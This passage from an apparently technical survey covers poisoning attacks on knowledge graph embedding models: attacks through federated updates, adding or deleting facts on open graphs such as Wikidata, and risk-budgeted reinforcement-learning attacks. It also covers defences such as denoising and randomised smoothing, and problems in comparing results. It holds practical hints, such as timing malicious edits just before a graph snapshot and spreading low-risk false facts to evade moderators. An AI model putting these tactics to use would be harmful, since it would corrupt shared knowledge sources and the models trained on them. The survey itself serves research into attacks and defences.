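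A simplified case shows why a participant would spread the attack over many rounds. Suppose three banks share a single number for Joe, the honest value is 1, and the attacker wants 0.5. If the attacker sends −0.5 once, the average is 0.5, but the honest banks' training then moves the value back towards 1, say by half the remaining distance each round. If the attacker instead sends 0 every round, the averages in the first three rounds are 0.67, 0.56 and 0.52, and the value settles at 0.5. Each update is less extreme than −0.5, and the effect lasts as long as the attacker keeps taking part.

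As their highlighted example, Zhou and colleagues report a 100% success rate for TransE on WN18RR, with the model's accuracy on its original task nearly unchanged. Their attacker has a large advantage over someone who edits a graph, because the attacker can set a vector directly with one update and correct any shortfall with the next. Someone editing the graph has to wait for the victim to retrain before trying again.

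This access is more realistic than stealing a bank's embeddings, but only accepted partners have it, and they have a reputation to lose. A server could look for a participant whose vectors differ sharply from the rest. However, honest participants also produce different vectors because their graphs differ, which would make an attacker harder to spot.

### Adding and deleting facts on an open graph

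Deletions usually do much more damage than additions in the tests, but for most outsiders adding a fact is the easier edit.

Bhardwaj points out that knowledge graphs often come from programs that extract facts from the web, or from content that users supply, which makes it easy to inject false data. An attacker can try to add a fact to such a graph by publishing a page that states it. Deleting a fact would mean removing it from every page that states it, and other people control those pages.

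The case is less clear for graphs that people edit directly. *RAG Safety* restricts its attacker to additions partly because, it says, many graphs such as Wikidata require extra permissions for editing or deletion. This overstates the difficulty on Wikidata, where ordinary users can remove a single statement from most entries. Deleting a whole entry does require special rights, but none of the attacks depends on doing that.

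Banerjee and colleagues also exclude deletions because they consider them very easy to detect. They base this on earlier work about ordinary graphs and don't test it on a knowledge graph. It could be wrong for an open knowledge graph, where a false statement stays visible to later readers but a missing one looks like any other gap in an incomplete graph. But Wikidata keeps a history of every change, so editors who monitor that history can find and undo a deletion as easily as an addition.

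The attack papers do not show how long a malicious edit would survive, because the researchers edited copies of benchmark graphs. Memariani and colleagues consider a graph that changes continually and a model whose owner retrains it periodically, so the timing of an edit would matter a great deal. If the owner copies the graph once a month and editors revert a false fact after three days, an edit made at a random time has about a one in ten chance of getting into the copy, while one made the day before the copy is almost certain to get in. Reverting the edit afterwards repairs the graph, but the model stays poisoned until its owner trains it again.

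The budgets of the untargeted attacks look least realistic. Editing 2% of FB15k-237 means about 5,400 changes, but 2% of a graph with a hundred million triples is two million. Editors would almost certainly notice that many edits, so a small percentage doesn't reliably indicate that an untargeted attack is practical.

Bhardwaj and colleagues presented their decoy addition attack as a white-box method, but the symmetry version may need less access because it reuses the target's own relation. If the attacker also picks decoys by rank, they only need to find the answer that the model ranks just below the correct one, which anyone who can query the model can do. This combination was also the most damaging version of the attack against multiplicative models on WN18RR.

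### Trading damage against the risk of exposure

Banerjee and colleagues say they were the first to include the risk of exposure in the attacker's problem. Their attacker looks for a set D of false facts that lowers the target's score as much as possible while keeping the total risk ρ(D) within a budget.

Their estimate of risk assumes that the graph's moderators check new facts with the KGE model itself. A fact f that the model gives a plausibility score of s(f) has the risk

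ρ(f) = 1 − s(f)

The risk of a set of facts is either the sum of their individual risks (SUM) or the highest of them (MAX). Suppose Karl can add three facts with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, or a single fact with a score of 0.4. Under SUM, both options have a risk of 0.6. Under MAX, the three facts have a risk of only 0.3, because moderators who judge each fact separately would find none of them very odd.

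Under this definition, stealth conflicts with damage. In CRIAGE's derivation, the gradient from an added fact is proportional to 1 − p. If the plausibility score is the probability p, that factor equals the fact's risk, so the lowest-risk facts change the model the least. The attacker can still gain by choosing facts whose gradients point in the most useful direction.

The attack finds them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of actions and learns which lead to a high reward. Each action adds one fact. On FB15k there are about 300 billion possible triples, so the program chooses the subject, the relation and the object in turn, with a separate neural network for each. This cuts the number of options it has to compare to about 31,000 per fact. The sequence ends when the risk budget runs out or after 50 facts. The reward is then

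((1 − 1/T) + ε) · (fall in the target's score)

where T is the length of the sequence and ε is a small constant. The first factor favours longer sequences, since spreading a fixed budget over more facts forces each one to be less risky.

Banerjee and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker only queries for scores and risks. However, the reward depends on the target's score after training on the edited graph, and the program runs 100 sequences per target. Taken literally, that means retraining the model 100 times. A real victim would not do that for an attacker, so the attacker would need a substitute model. At the 15 minutes per run that Lawrence and colleagues needed on FB15k-237, the search would take 25 hours for one target.

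They compared the attack with direct addition and CRIAGE, neither of which limits risk, and allowed it 70% to 100% of the risk those attacks incurred. The table shows the MRR of 100 targets drawn from the 500 highest-scoring test facts, using the SUM measure.

| Graph and model | No attack | Direct addition | CRIAGE | 70% of risk | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k, TransE | 0.33 | 0.27 | – | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
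| FB15k, TransR | 0.31 | 0.24 | – | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, DistMult | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransE | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.30 | – | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| WN18, DistMult | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

In five of the six rows, the attack matches direct addition with 80% of the risk, which is a modest saving. It never quite matches CRIAGE, even with the full budget. There is also no control with random additions, which accounted for half of TransE's losses on WN18 in the 2019 experiment. Against facts that the model scores as implausible, the attack needed about 90% of the risk to match direct addition. Banerjee and colleagues explain that facts related to such a target tend to be implausible too, which makes them risky to add.

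The researchers also made the two older attacks meet the budget by discarding their riskiest additions. Both then lost their effect faster than the new attack did. This supports planning for risk from the start, although neither older attack was designed to work with some of its edits removed.

The experiment measured risk by its own definition. No human or automatic moderator tried to catch the false facts, so the results don't show how often they would be detected. Real moderators might also consider who made an edit, whether it cites a source, and how many similar edits arrived that day. They could find 50 mildly plausible facts from one new account more suspicious than a single strange one.

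### Changing the stored embeddings

An attacker who can write to the victim's files could alter the trained embeddings instead of the graph. The change would take effect without retraining. *LLMAtKGE* credits Kapoor and colleagues with an untargeted attack that modifies the model's parameters directly. Such an attack requires more access than any white-box attack on the graph, because reading the vectors is not enough.

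Embeddings can also change without an attacker. *New publication at ESWC 2026* (Bio-Ontology Research Group, 2026) lists several causes, including quantisation (storing each number with fewer digits), noise added to protect privacy, and continual updates.

Song and colleagues' denoising defence addresses this kind of disturbance. Denoising usually means adding random noise to a vector and training the model to recover the original. The defence adds this as an extra training signal and treats the KGE model as an energy-based system, one that assigns low energy to plausible inputs. Learning to remove small amounts of noise amounts to learning the direction in which an input becomes more plausible, a known mathematical result called score matching. The model therefore gets stable gradients around its learned embeddings.

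They also measure how large a change the model can withstand, using randomised smoothing. This technique adds random noise to the embeddings many times and takes the answer that wins most often. In the usual version, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the winning answer cannot change as long as the embeddings move by less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ is the share of noisy trials that the winner takes, p₂ is the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.1 and Joe wins 90% of the trials against 10% for Alice, the radius is 0.05 · (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies and not to the original model's single answer.

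Song and colleagues report better predictions and greater robustness on widely used benchmark graphs, across several categories of KGE model. The gains held under large perturbations and in multi-step queries, where small errors can accumulate. These tests concern noise in the embeddings. Song and colleagues count noisy triples among the causes of that noise, but a poisoned graph acts through retraining, which can move a vector far in a direction the attacker chose. In the one-number example for CRIAGE, a single false triple moved the object's vector by about 0.5, well outside a radius of 0.13. A certificate for one set of trained embeddings therefore gives no guarantee about the model the next training run produces.

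### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

The same attack can produce quite different results in two papers. Zhang and colleagues found that direct additions lowered TransE's MRR by 0.18 on WN18 and by 0.02 on FB15k. Banerjee and colleagues ran the attack on the same model and graphs and found drops of 0.12 and 0.06. Zhang's group drew its targets at random from the test set, while Banerjee's group drew them from the highest-scoring facts.

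Which of two attacks does more damage can also differ between studies. Banerjee and colleagues found that CRIAGE damaged DistMult more than direct addition did on both graphs. In the decoy study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, direct addition did more damage on WN18RR. That study used different targets and a wider neighbourhood, so neither result refutes the other.

The choice of targets can itself make a model look fragile or robust. *LLMAtKGE* attacked only triples that all four models ranked first, to reduce randomness. This rule probably favours facts with a reverse triple even more strongly than the usual selection does. It could also leave few targets on WN18RR, where TransE ranks few test triples first.

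Budgets are also hard to compare because Lawrence and colleagues retrained the model separately for each target, while most others made the edits for all targets together. In the decoy study, the symmetry attack on FB15k-237 added two false triples per target for up to 5,359 targets, or up to about 10,700 false triples in total (4% of the training set). The model was therefore trained on each target's two edits along with thousands of others. An attacker with only one target would probably do less damage with the same two edits.

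Dividing the damage by the number of edits would not fix this, because later edits usually add less than earlier ones. Nor is there a conversion between a fall in MRR and the success rates of *MaSS* and the federated attack. A report that others could compare with their own would have to state:

- how the researchers chose the targets, what rank each had before the attack, and how many had a reverse triple in the training graph
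- which triples the attacker could edit, including the exact definition of the neighbourhood
- the number of edits per target and in total, and whether the model was retrained once for all targets or separately for each
- everything the attacker could read, and where the list of targets came from
- the victim's loss, batch size and random seeds, and whether each relation had a separate vector for the reverse direction
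- which known facts the evaluation filter removed, with the same filter before and after the attack
- the results of retraining on the unchanged graph, and of random edits drawn from the attacker's own candidates
- each target's rank before and after the attack, over several training runs
- how many of the added facts would fail a simple type check
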